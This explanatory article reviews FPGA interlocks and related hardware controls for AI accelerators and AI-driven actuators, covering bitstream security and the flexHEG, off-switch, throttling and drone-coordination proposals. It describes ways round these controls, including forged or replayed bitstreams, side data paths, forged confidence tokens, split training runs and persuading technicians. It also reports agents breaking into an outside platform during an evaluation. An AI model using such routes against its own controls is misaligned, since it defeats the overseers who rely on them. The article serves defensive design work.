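# How Tamper-Resistant Are Reconfigurable-Logic Safety Layers for AI Systems?

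## What a programmable-logic interlock is and what its safety rests on

A programmable-logic interlock is a reprogrammable chip that sits on the only path between a controller and something the controller can affect, such as a motor or a network link, and blocks whatever a rule forbids. The door switch on a microwave oven is also an interlock, because it cuts the power when the door opens, whatever the timer is doing. Interlocks are appealing for AI controllers because the rule sits in separate hardware and does not rely on the AI system behaving well. The chip is usually a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit is set by a file the owner loads after manufacture. This is convenient, but it is also the main worry, because anyone who can load a different file can change the circuit.

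Suppose an AI system drives a motor by sending it speed commands, and an FPGA sits between the two. A simple circuit in the FPGA compares the speed in each command with 300 revolutions per minute and passes the command on only if the speed is lower. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical effect, and the FPGA is its gate.

If the gate loses power or breaks, the motor should stop. Engineers say that an interlock fails closed if it blocks the protected resource when the interlock itself stops working. "Closed" here is meant in the sense of a closed door, not a closed electrical switch, which conducts. An FPGA cannot provide this on its own. The board's designer has to wire the motor so that it turns only while the gate keeps sending an active permission signal, which a dead chip cannot send.

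The gate can limit the motor only if the chip holds the right circuit, that circuit stays there for as long as the motor is in use, and no command can reach the motor by another route. Most published security work on FPGAs concerns how the circuit is loaded.

### From source code to running circuit

The reprogrammable part of an FPGA, the fabric, is a grid of small cells joined by configurable wiring. The typical cell is a lookup table, a tiny memory that lists an output for every combination of inputs. Depending on its contents, it can act as an AND gate or as a piece of the comparator that checks the motor's speed. The file that fills the tables and sets the wiring is the bitstream. A large FPGA has room for far more than a speed gate. Duncan, Rahman and colleagues, in *FPGA Bitstream Security*, mention a Xilinx chip from 2019 with over nine million logic cells. But very small changes to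 the file can matter. If the designer stores the speed limit as a number, a limit of 300 is 100101100 in binary, and setting the next bit to the left, which is worth 512, raises the limit to 812.

The bitstream begins as source code in a hardware description language. *Volatile FPGA design security* (Drimer, 2008) describes the steps that follow. One program translates the code into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Others assign each component to a particular cell and each connection to particular wires, and the last encodes the result as a bitstream. Until then, the design is a set of files on an ordinary computer, and someone with access to the intermediate files can alter the circuit before any protection exists.

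The chip maker's software then protects the finished file. For Altera's Agilex 5 FPGAs, the software encrypts the bitstream and then signs it, according to Frost in *Security*. Design software from Xilinx, now part of AMD, generates a key file along with the encrypted bitstream and saves both in the same directory (Xilinx, 2023), so the engineer's workstation is the first place to look for a stolen key.

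A technician loads the decryption key into the chip through JTAG, a port for programming and debugging. On Xilinx's UltraScale chips, the key can't be read back through this port. The chip can store the key in a small battery-backed memory or in fuses, which it burns permanently. Battery-backed memory can be erased in an emergency, but batteries fail and some tolerate heat badly. Fuses need no upkeep, but Xilinx rates them less secure because they can never be cleared. Altera also lets the chip encrypt the key with a value derived from its own physical irregularities, and the encrypted key is then stored in external memory.

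Where the bitstream is stored depends on the kind of chip. The most common FPGAs hold their configuration in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. They reload it at every power-up from a separate memory chip on the board, so someone with access to the board can intercept the file in transit. Other FPGAs keep the configuration inside, in flash memory or in antifuses (links that a programmer sets once). This removes the transfer across the board but requires extra manufacturing steps and lowers speed and density. A speed gate needs so little logic that these drawbacks hardly matter, which is a decent argument for flash. However, flash FPGAs still accept new bitstreams through their programming ports. In the PolarFire family, a built-in controller has to authenticate and decrypt each one before writing it, as Microchip's *Bitstream Security* describes. Microchip also sells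 permanent locks that make such a chip one-time programmable, after which nobody can change the rule, even to correct it.

When an SRAM chip powers up, the file goes to the configuration engine, the fixed circuitry that receives, checks, decrypts and loads bitstreams. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) count five interfaces through which a file can enter the engine on UltraScale chips. One of them, the internal configuration access port, is accessible from inside the fabric, so a running circuit can use it. If the file is signed, the engine checks the signature while the file is still encrypted. It then decrypts the contents, writes them into the fabric and starts the circuit.

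When the check fails, an UltraScale chip does not start. It locks its configuration interface until someone resets it or, if the designer has enabled the option, clears itself and loads a fallback bitstream. The fallback is safe for the motor only if its speed limit is the same or stricter.

A chip that can check its configuration file does not necessarily require the check. On UltraScale chips, two fuses determine whether files must be encrypted or signed. While they stay unburned, the file's own settings determine whether it gets any protection, so a chip that starts up every day from a signed bitstream will also accept an unsigned one. Xilinx leaves the choice to the customer, but warns that a chip with either fuse burned cannot run the company's own test files and that it will not take such a chip back as a faulty return. On Altera's chips, programming the owner's key into the fuses permanently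 turns on authentication, according to the company's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025). The state of these fuses is among the first facts to ask for when judging an existing interlock.

### Secrecy, authenticity and availability

Secrecy means that outsiders cannot read the bitstream. Authenticity means that the bitstream comes from an approved source and that nobody has altered it. Availability means that the chip receives a working bitstream and runs it. The industry worked on secrecy first because its customers feared that their designs would be copied. According to Duncan and colleagues, Xilinx introduced bitstream encryption in 2001 and on-chip authentication only in 2009.

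For a safety gate, the integrity of the design matters more than its secrecy, because the main danger is that someone else puts their own circuit in the chip. The motor's owner could print the 300 limit on the casing without making the gate less safe. Publishing the whole design may help an adversary find a bug, but it helps an auditor just as much.

*Authentication of FPGA Bitstreams* (Drimer, 2007) works through the example of a fictional voting-machine maker. The company publishes its source code, along with the software version and settings needed to compile it into the same bitstream every time. It also publishes an authentication code, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for that bitstream. The city buying the machines reads the source, compiles it, attaches the published code and loads the result. The machines then run a design the city has inspected, and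 no third party can make a different bitstream that they will accept. The same argument applies to a design that enforces a speed limit instead of counting votes. The authentication check establishes who approved the file, but not whether the rule in it is good, which the city can judge by reading the published source.

Encryption stops a forger without the key from writing a sensible file from scratch, but Drimer shows that it does not stop an attacker from altering an existing one. In a common mode of encryption called cipher block chaining, an attacker who flips chosen bits of the encrypted file also flips the bits at the same positions in part of the decrypted file, without learning the key. A neighbouring block decrypts to garbage, but that block may configure a part of the chip where errors do no harm. Ordinary checksums do not prevent this attack, because they are designed to catch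 accidental errors and an attacker can recompute them.

Authentication does not show whether a bitstream is current. A bitstream that the owner approved two years ago, with a limit of 900, is still authentic after the owner has lowered the limit to 300. Drimer points out that the FPGAs of 2007 kept no memory from one configuration to the next, so an attacker could record an old file and reload it later. Duncan and colleagues describe some newer flash FPGAs that address this by comparing a version number in the file with bits stored permanently in the chip.

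No check on the file can protect availability. An attacker who reaches the configuration port can start a load that is bound to fail and leave the chip empty, and an attacker with physical access can unplug it. If the gate fails closed, the motor then stops, which is only a nuisance if it drives a conveyor belt. If it drives a cooling pump, stopping it may be the harm the attacker wanted, and a gate that fails closed is then the wrong design, or at least an insufficient one.

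### When a stolen key lets a thief forge

A gate does not need secrecy, so whether the theft of a decryption key matters depends on how the chip checks authenticity.

Many chips use one shared secret key both to decrypt the bitstream and to authenticate it. AES-GCM, which UltraScale chips offer, works this way, so anyone who has the key to verify a bitstream can also produce one that passes. Xilinx's older 7-Series uses a separate key for authentication, but *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) explains that this key is stored inside the encrypted bitstream and that nothing verifies it independently. Anyone who gets through the encryption can therefore insert their own key and compute a matching code, and the chip will accept the forged bitstream.

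With digital signatures, the developer signs with a private key that never has to leave its premises, and the chip verifies with a public key that cannot be used for signing. UltraScale chips receive the public key with the bitstream and compare its fingerprint with one burned into their fuses, so an attacker cannot simply supply another key. AMD's *Data Integrity* (2025) describes theft of the public key as "of limited value". In 2007 Drimer rejected signatures for this purpose because the circuitry took up too much silicon, but chips from both Xilinx and Altera now include it.

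| Protection scheme | What the chip holds | What a thief of the chip's keys can do |
|---|---|---|
| 7-Series: encryption with a separate authentication code | Shared secret key | Read the design and forge bitstreams |
| UltraScale: AES-GCM | Shared secret key | Read the design and forge bitstreams |
| UltraScale: encryption plus RSA signature | Shared secret key and fingerprint of the public key | Read the design |
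| UltraScale: RSA signature alone | Fingerprint of the public key | Nothing new, since the design was never secret |

The protections in the last two rows hold only if the fuse that forces signature checking is burned and the engine works correctly, which researchers have shown it does not on some chips. On UltraScale chips, the second-to-last row is safer than the bottom row, because Ender and colleagues found a way to bypass the signature check when the bitstream is signed but not encrypted. In theory, though, the bottom row best suits a gate with public rules.

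Security also depends on how many machines share a key. Drimer's survey describes an early FPGA family, Actel's 60RS, in which the vendor put the same key into every chip. The design software also contained the key, so one successful extraction would have let an attacker decrypt every customer's bitstreams. Giving each motor gate its own key limits the damage to one motor, but someone then has to keep track of all the keys.

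### Keeping the circuit in place

The steps described so far all happen before the system starts operating. AMD tells its customers that a device that has booted securely must then maintain that security, and that they share responsibility with AMD for protecting it at run time.

A circuit can change after it is loaded. Modern FPGAs normally support partial reconfiguration, which replaces part of the circuit while the rest keeps running, and a circuit connected to the internal configuration port may be able to rewrite any part of the fabric. A speed gate doesn't need this feature, so its design should leave that port unconnected. Attackers can also flip configuration bits with voltage glitches or laser light, and natural radiation flips them by accident. Most accidental flips do nothing, since Drimer estimates that even a full design uses only about a tenth of the chip's configurable resources,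 but one could still hit the bit worth 512.

Defences against alteration come in three kinds, which product literature tends to blur. A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter, a tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone altered it, and a tamper-responsive device reacts to the attempt by erasing its keys or disabling itself. A claim may also cover only part of a system. For example, Xilinx lists battery-backed key storage as "tamper resistant" and explains in a footnote that there is no path for reading out the key. The claim does not cover the motor's speed limit.

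Altera's newer devices can provide evidence of tampering by sending signed measurements of their configuration to an outside computer, which compares them with the expected values. Altera calls this platform attestation. The motor's owner could use it to detect that the gate no longer holds the approved circuit, but it would not slow the motor unless the owner had arranged for a bad or missing report to cut the power.

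Agilex 5 chips can also respond to tampering. They monitor their clock, voltage and temperature for signs of interference, and the owner can set them to lock, wipe the configuration or erase the encryption key. Any of these responses may stop the gate working, so their safety depends on wiring that stops the motor when that happens.

Microchip's *FPGA Programmed Content Integrity Checking and Programming File Tracking using Cryptographic Digests* (2025) describes another approach, used in the company's flash FPGAs. During programming, the chip computes and stores a digest, a fingerprint of its own configuration. At power-up or on request, it computes the digest again and compares the two. Dedicated hardware makes the comparison, but on a mismatch at power-up it raises a flag inside the fabric, and the customer has to design the logic that acts on it. That logic is part of the configuration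 that failed the check, so a careful designer would want something outside the fabric to hold the motor still until the check has passed. Each check also wears the flash cells slightly, so repeating it all day is not a good solution.

### Other routes to the motor

The interlock works only if every command to the motor passes through the gate. Commands could bypass it through a maintenance socket or a second network connection on the motor's drive electronics, or through a short wire connecting the gate's input to its output. Locked enclosures and sensors make such changes harder, but somebody first has to draw the wiring and confirm that the gate is on the only path to the motor.

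A command can also get around the rule even when it passes through the chip. Suppose the drive electronics accept a message that changes the unit of speed from revolutions per minute to revolutions per second. The gate compares only numbers, so it still passes a command of 250, which the drive electronics now interpret as 15,000 revolutions per minute. This can happen with the approved circuit unaltered. To prevent it, the gate has to pass only message types on a short list and block all others, and whoever draws up the list needs to have read the drive's manual.

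## Proposed interlocks for AI accelerators and agent actuators

Researchers have proposed interlocks beside AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, and in front of the actuators that an AI agent controls, as with the motor gate. An interlock beside the accelerators could limit what people compute with them. Most of these designs exist only on paper. Of the FPGA interlocks described below, engineers have built and measured only one, which is a prototype intended for a medical scanner and involves no AI.

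### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed proposal for accelerators is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) contains an early version. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

A company might promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation. Other companies or governments may want to check this, but the company may not want to show them its model or code. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a small computer, the Guarantee Processor, to each accelerator. It would check the accelerator's work against the agreed rule and issue a signed certificate if the rule held. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from physical tampering.

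The certificate is reliable only if the data behind it is accurate. A plug-in card could read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, but the readings would pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might fake them on the way. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a component on the main data path, which they call the interlock, so that data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it. The Guarantee Processor would at least be able to read a buffer that the data passes through, and ideally it would also control the encryption hardware there.

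This arrangement lets inspectors treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designer has less to disclose and nobody has to trust its internal workings as much. However, the interlock has to keep up with the traffic, so it may need replacing when faster accelerators arrive.

The interlock would also control which accelerators can work together. Each Guarantee Processor would generate a key for its outgoing data and give that key only to approved recipients, so no other machine could read the data. To save effort, each sender would use the same key for all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromised one recipient could then read or forge messages from every machine that sends to it. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a record of past messages with a private key, which would expose forgeries.

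Their main worked example counts arithmetic operations across many accelerators. Each interlock would keep a separate count for every machine whose work could have influenced its data, and attach the whole list to whatever it sends. A single running total per machine would count some operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. For a million machines, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

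### Where the interlock could go

The interlock could be a block of circuitry on the accelerator's own die, a separate small chip beside it, part of the accelerator's memory, or a component further away that relays network traffic. An interlock inside the accelerator would be hard for an attacker to remove, but only the manufacturer can put one there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of such work to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

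A component outside the accelerator could be added to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and a data-centre operator can swap one maker's card for another's. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards, which sit in this position, to isolate customers' virtual machines. However, the large cloud companies run their own network management and encryption on these cards, and replacing those systems would be expensive.

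Some traffic also bypasses the network card. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators. The cards Petrie and Aarne have in mind carry traffic between racks, so all 72 accelerators could work on one task without sending anything through the interlock. A separate network connects the machines to the internet and to storage, and a third handles maintenance. Like a spare socket on the motor's drive, these connections offer a way around the interlock, and whoever installs it has to guard or remove them.

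Nobody had built the flexHEG interlock when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power consumption, which gives some evidence of what the chip is doing, but it does not control the chip's data. They outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source Guarantee Processor. If it proved easy to integrate with existing hardware, they thought deployment could happen within two to four years. Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules".

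*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares an enclosed Guarantee Processor with the performance counters already built into accelerators. It recommends the counters for near-term domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements that need more assurance. The enclosed processor is easier to harden physically but creates a single point of failure.

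### The case for using an FPGA

Petrie and Aarne specify "FPGA and/or general-purpose processor capability", so an FPGA is optional. But they give three reasons for running some or all of the rule-checking on an FPGA, all concerning trust between parties who suspect each other.

An FPGA's configuration can be open to public audit. A government that distrusts the manufacturer could check the official bitstream against published source code, as in Drimer's voting-machine example.

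The fabric also repeats the same few kinds of cell many times, so an inspector who takes a chip apart and photographs it may find it easier to spot a patch that differs from its neighbours. In an ordinary processor, most regions look different from one another anyway.

Finally, the owner can load any of several equivalent variants of a circuit. This hinders hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious changes to a circuit, because someone who plants one at the factory has to guess which cells will later hold the important logic. If the owner compiles the rule into many different layouts and picks one after delivery, a Trojan aimed at a particular cell may miss that logic. Petrie and Aarne claim only that this makes many Trojans impractical.

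These arguments apply much less to the configuration engine, which every variant has to pass through, than to the fabric. An audit of the bitstream shows what the chip should be running, but people still have to trust the engine to load that bitstream and reject others. This trust matters even more for flexHEG because its rules are meant to be updated.

Alternatively, the designers could publish the plans of a custom chip and compare them with scans of randomly chosen samples. They could also buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and take a majority vote. Petrie and Aarne warn that using more manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages legitimate use.

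### Which data paths an external FPGA could handle

An accelerator's data paths differ widely in speed. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. They then estimate how much work encrypting each path would take.

Their chosen cipher, AES-256, uses 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, or roughly 50 in total. Authenticating the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. Encrypting and authenticating 3 × 10^12 bytes of memory traffic per second would therefore take 3 × 10^12 × 75 = 2.25 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about 11% of an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second.

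| Path | Traffic per second | Operations per second to encrypt it | Share of an H100's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |

The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly gives the memory figure as 3,000 instead of 128, but its answer of 0.5% is correct for 128.

These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates of the workload. Ideally, the interlock would handle it in dedicated encryption circuits, without using the accelerator's arithmetic units. An external FPGA also needs enough fast connections to move the data in and out.

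Such connections exist for PCIe and the ordinary network. Altera lists a production FPGA card with a 16-lane, fifth-generation PCIe connection and Ethernet at up to 400 gigabits per second. That kind of PCIe connection can carry 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which matches the H100 figure. The Ethernet speed is half the 800 gigabits per second of the fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne discuss. An external FPGA is at least plausible on these two paths, although the listing doesn't show that encryption and rule-checking would fit in the same FPGA and run at full speed.

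NVLink is much harder to interlock. Its 900 gigabytes per second is nine times what a 400-gigabit Ethernet link carries in both directions combined, so each accelerator would probably need several such cards or a purpose-built device. The builder would also need Nvidia's cooperation, because the connection is proprietary. The memory path can't be interlocked this way, because an H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no cable or socket where anyone could insert another chip.

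If an interlock is too slow to authenticate all traffic, it could check a pseudorandom sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest this as a way to get partial protection with less processing.

### An FPGA between agents and actuators

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose an FPGA layer for groups of AI agents that control machines, such as a swarm of drones. They argue that these systems fail mainly because of how their parts interact, such as when a message arrives too late or an agent skips an authorization step under pressure. Software can impose rules on these interactions, but its timing varies with the operating system and the network.

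The proposed design has three layers. In the software layer, language models, planners and sensor programs propose actions. The FPGA layer releases an action only if it meets timing and authorization rules. In the third layer, simple analog or embedded circuits close to the actuators limit movement and thrust and handle emergency stops, regardless of what the other two layers do.

The software reduces each proposal to a token and sends the FPGA that token instead of the full plan. A token is a short record that may contain a topic, the sender's identity, a confidence level, a timestamp, an expiry time and priority flags. The rules are written as a Petri net, a mathematical model in which a step can happen only when the required tokens are present.

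Suppose three rescue drones may take off only if each has reported ready within the last two seconds and a human operator has approved the flight. The FPGA would discard older reports and release the take-off command once it had a current report from each drone and the operator's approval. This check requires a clock and a few comparisons, but no information about the rescue plan.

Borghoff and colleagues state that they have no complete FPGA prototype, results from compiling the design for a chip, or performance measurements. They also do not analyse attacks on the FPGA or its bitstream. Their argument that hardware would make the timing predictable is reasonable, but the size and speed of the circuit are unknown.

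They also leave open how the rules should change when drones join, leave or fail during a mission. If the system rewrites the circuit during the mission, it needs partial reconfiguration, which a cautious designer would leave out of a safety gate. If the rules are in a table that the circuit reads, anyone who can write to the table controls the gate.

The separate physical limits are the least speculative part of the design, because many machines already have them. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robots run by AI agents, treats the robot's own joint limits, watchdog timers and emergency stops as the "innermost and most authoritative layer". Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, propose a hard-coded, non-AI check that would validate every action and could stop an agent from overheating a boiler. Their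 design is also conceptual and does not call for an FPGA.

A small fixed circuit of this kind may be enough for a single motor with one speed limit. An FPGA is easier to justify when several signals have to arrive in the right order within microseconds, or when the owner expects to change the rule.

### A working interlock for an MRI scanner

In *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System*, Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues (2026) built and measured an FPGA interlock designed for an ultra-high-field MRI scanner, whose magnet can lose helium and its superconducting state if something goes wrong. They used the GateMate, a low-cost FPGA from the German company Cologne Chip.

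The circuit receives readings such as voltages and temperatures from across the scanner. It compares each reading with a threshold and raises a kill-switch signal if the reading is too high. At the chip's clock speed of 40 megahertz, the signal comes 25 nanoseconds after the last byte of the reading reaches the comparison logic. When the reading comes over Ethernet, the slowest connection, the delay is about 3 microseconds. The design uses 37.6% of the chip's lookup tables, so there is room for more rules. The tests used synthetic readings, not readings from a working scanner.

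Some features of this design would suit an AI interlock. The designers set the thresholds when they compile the circuit, so software cannot raise a limit during operation, and changing one requires loading a new bitstream. They also used open-source design tools and published the design, so an auditor can inspect every step from source code to bitstream and rebuild the bitstream years later.

Burtsev and colleagues consider faults, radiation and the gradual degradation of long-running systems, but not attackers. They describe no encryption or authentication of the bitstream, which the chip loads from a separate flash memory on the board. They mention a checksum, but that does not stop deliberate changes. The packets that carry the readings contain a protocol code, an identifier and a value, but nothing that proves who sent them. Someone with access to the connection could therefore report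 a normal temperature while the equipment overheated.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, points out that accidental faults and deliberate attacks can cause the same unsafe physical result. But passing a test against accidental faults provides little evidence of resistance to attacks, because an attacker can choose the one false reading that passes.

Anyone who adapts the design should also check what happens when the chip is not running. Burtsev and colleagues recommend restarting it from time to time to counter degradation, and measured a reload time of 40.48 milliseconds. That is more than a million times longer than the 25-nanosecond response, and the circuit cannot compare readings while it reloads. The alarm signal goes high when there is a fault, and a dead chip cannot be relied on to send it. The interlock therefore fails closed only if the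 wiring outside the chip treats the loss of the FPGA as an alarm, and Burtsev and colleagues do not describe such wiring. They note that shutting down an MRI system is costly and can itself be dangerous, as stopping a cooling pump can be.

### Two designs in fixed silicon

Two other proposals avoid the risk of a replaced bitstream by building the control into the accelerator during manufacture.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each chip. Each block would do a minor but necessary job, such as sending data left or right, until its usage allowance ran out. The allowance is zero when the chip powers up. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authority, and the authority returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and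 then subtracts one for each operation. An old licence cannot be reused because the next random number is different. The authority never has to send an "off" command, which is useful if thieves have taken the chips somewhere it cannot reach.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors in total, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the useful logic beside them, whereas a flexHEG interlock may present only one target.

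The authority's signing key is still a weak point, since anyone who stole it could license every chip that relies on it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars. Petrie treats defending against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious goal. Nobody has built the design, and a mistake in the blocks would be hard to correct after manufacture.

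*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing an accelerator down instead of stopping it, using four controls on its memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory that all the cores share. The first reduces the cache's size, the second delays access to it, and the third limits how often it responds. The fourth control restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core.

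The controls were tested in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 accelerator. A language model first processes the prompt (prefill), then produces its answer piece by piece (decode). Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by 80% but decode speed by only 3%. Multiplying the cache delay by eight reduced decode speed by 80% and prefill speed by 3%. An operator who wanted to slow both phases would therefore need more than one control. The controls generally slowed six ordinary programs much less than the AI workload, although one that relies on the cores' internal memory also slowed noticeably.

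The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach its full effect. At the A100's 1,410 megahertz, that is about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds that Ma and colleagues report. Each control needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements. An 80% cut in speed makes a task take five times as long, which gives people time to investigate but does not prevent the AI system from finishing.

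Ma and colleagues consider an AI system with broad control of the software and a human attacker with physical access to the chip. But they assume that neither can alter the on-chip hardware, so they do not test tamper resistance.

### What the designs can check

These devices act on signals, tokens, licences and counts. None of them can tell what an AI system intends.

| Design | How far it has got | What it can check | What it cannot check |
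|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG interlock | Proposal, with a power-measurement prototype | How much computation took place and which accelerators exchanged data | Whether a model within the limit is dangerous |
| FPGA coordination layer | Proposal | Whether the required tokens are present, current and authorized | Whether a token describes the action truthfully |
| GateMate interlock | Working prototype | Whether a reported reading exceeds a fixed threshold | Whether the reading is genuine |
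| Embedded off-switches | Proposal | Whether the chip has a valid licence | What the chip is computing |
| Hardware throttling | Simulation | Nothing about behaviour, since it acts on an outside trigger | Whether the AI system is misbehaving |

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes a "decision gate", which screens a robot's plan for misunderstood instructions or unsafe meaning, from an "action gate", which limits the low-level commands that carry out the plan. An FPGA interlock is suited to the second job, but checking those commands may not reveal an unsafe plan. A robot arm may make exactly the same movements, at the same speed and with the same force, whether it hands a knife to a cook or to a toddler.

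*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (June 2026) describes a laboratory system with the same limitation. A software gate between a language-model agent and ion-trapping equipment enforces limits such as a cap on radio-frequency power, even if the agent does not cooperate. The design does not address whether the experiment makes sense.

In the design by Borghoff and colleagues, the FPGA also depends on the software for the contents of its tokens. It can require a confidence level of at least 90%, but an AI system that writes its own confidence level can write 95%. Human approval is a better check if the agent cannot forge it. For instance, the operator's button could have its own wire to the FPGA, or the operator's device could sign each approval with a key that the agent cannot reach.

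A flexHEG rule limiting the amount of computation is easier to state precisely, but a developer could try to evade it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. The developer would save the partly trained model, reload it as "outside data" and restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data, or that the system make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

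## Stating who the interlock must withstand

An interlock that blocks every forbidden command from an AI system may still fail against a technician with a programming cable, so calling it secure means little until someone writes down who might attack it. Buyers should write this threat statement before looking at any chip, because those who start with the brochure tend to worry about the attacks the vendor has already dealt with.

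A useful statement covers who the adversary is, what access and time they have, what they want, whether they must stay hidden, and how many devices they have to defeat. For the motor gate, it might read, "The gate must withstand a contractor who spends an hour alone with the motor, wants it to run faster than 300 revolutions per minute, would lose the contract if caught, and has one gate to defeat." That is enough to start choosing protections. A locked cabinet and a numbered seal would probably help against this contractor, but protection against laboratory lasers would waste money.

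Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, study AI models on devices that an attacker can pick up, such as drones and heart monitors. They argue that a security claim should state the time, equipment, measurements and captured devices available to the attacker. They also sort attackers by access. Some can only send inputs and watch the outputs, some control software on the device, some hold the device, and some also have a laboratory where they can open the chip. These kinds of access are not strictly ordered, because someone holding a device does not automatically control its protected software, and some attackers can cause electrical faults using software alone. In their assessment, protecting an FPGA's configuration helps against attackers who control the software or hold the device, but withstanding an attacker with a laboratory requires a separate physical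 barrier.

The statement should also specify whether a stopped motor counts as a successful attack, as it might with the cooling pump. An attacker who wants to stop the motor may only have to set off the gate's tamper alarm. Oesch and colleagues warn that someone could shut down a satellite or a heart monitor this way at a critical moment.

### Four adversaries

The AI system itself can act only through software, but it can send the interlock any command, run code on any computer it can reach, and keep trying for as long as it runs. This adversary is no longer hypothetical. According to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Petrie and Aarne's threat models for flexHEG cover companies, states and thieves, but not an AI system attacking its own interlock.

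The extent of this adversary's software access is the most important thing to settle. An AI system that can reach only the gate's input is much easier to withstand than one that can also reach the computer where engineers prepare new bitstreams. The statement should also cover persuasion, because an AI system that talks a technician into loading a file has gained the technician's access, and a defence designed only against software will not help.

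Insiders already have legitimate access. A designer can write a flaw into the rule, a key holder can approve a bad bitstream, a technician can reach the ports and cables, and an operator can change settings or ignore alarms. Authentication does little against the designer or the key holder. Oesch and colleagues leave stolen signing keys out of their main scenario, which assumes an honest owner and a trustworthy release process. These assumptions are a reasonable way to limit a study, but a buyer has to decide whether they are true. A statement that allows for only one dishonest employee would not cover a case like the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of employees there took part in modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

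A supply-chain actor alters the device or its design before the owner receives it, and may have no access to it afterwards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider states that help to design hardware they will later be subject to. Such a state might steer the design of an enclosure so that it is weak against a particular kind of laser attack. Reviewers would find this hard to spot, because the science of physical defences is less settled than cryptography and offers fewer ways to prove a design correct.

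Aarne and Petrie also write that commercial chip makers usually design for weaker adversaries than a treaty would face and cut back on security testing to release products quickly, and that their customers are poorly equipped to notice. A vendor can therefore honestly call a chip secure while having a much weaker attacker in mind than the buyer does.

Physically present attackers range from a visitor with a screwdriver and ten minutes to a state that owns the building and can take years. No single defence suits both, so "physical access" is too vague for a threat statement. The statement should specify how long the attacker has, what tools they bring, whether they can take the device away, and how many spare devices they can destroy while practising. It should also specify who is responsible for the physical barrier around the device. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) leaves coatings and enclosures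 to the company that builds the equipment, so a buyer who asks only the chip maker may find that nobody has provided them.

### Covert and overt adversaries

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break a rule only if they expect to avoid detection, from overt adversaries, who do not care whether they are detected. They apply the distinction to four uses of flexHEG.

In domestic regulation, the AI company is the covert adversary. Whistleblowers could expose it, so it can tell only a few trusted employees about the tampering. Random inspections would probably reveal widespread tampering, so it can alter only a small number of devices, which it might later report as lost. It may prefer to exploit a firmware flaw, since it could then deny having known about the flaw.

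When states use the hardware to verify compliance with a treaty, the adversary is a state, but still a covert one, because cheating openly would reveal its noncompliance to the other parties. This adversary may assign hundreds of specialists to the tampering and may have helped design the hardware.

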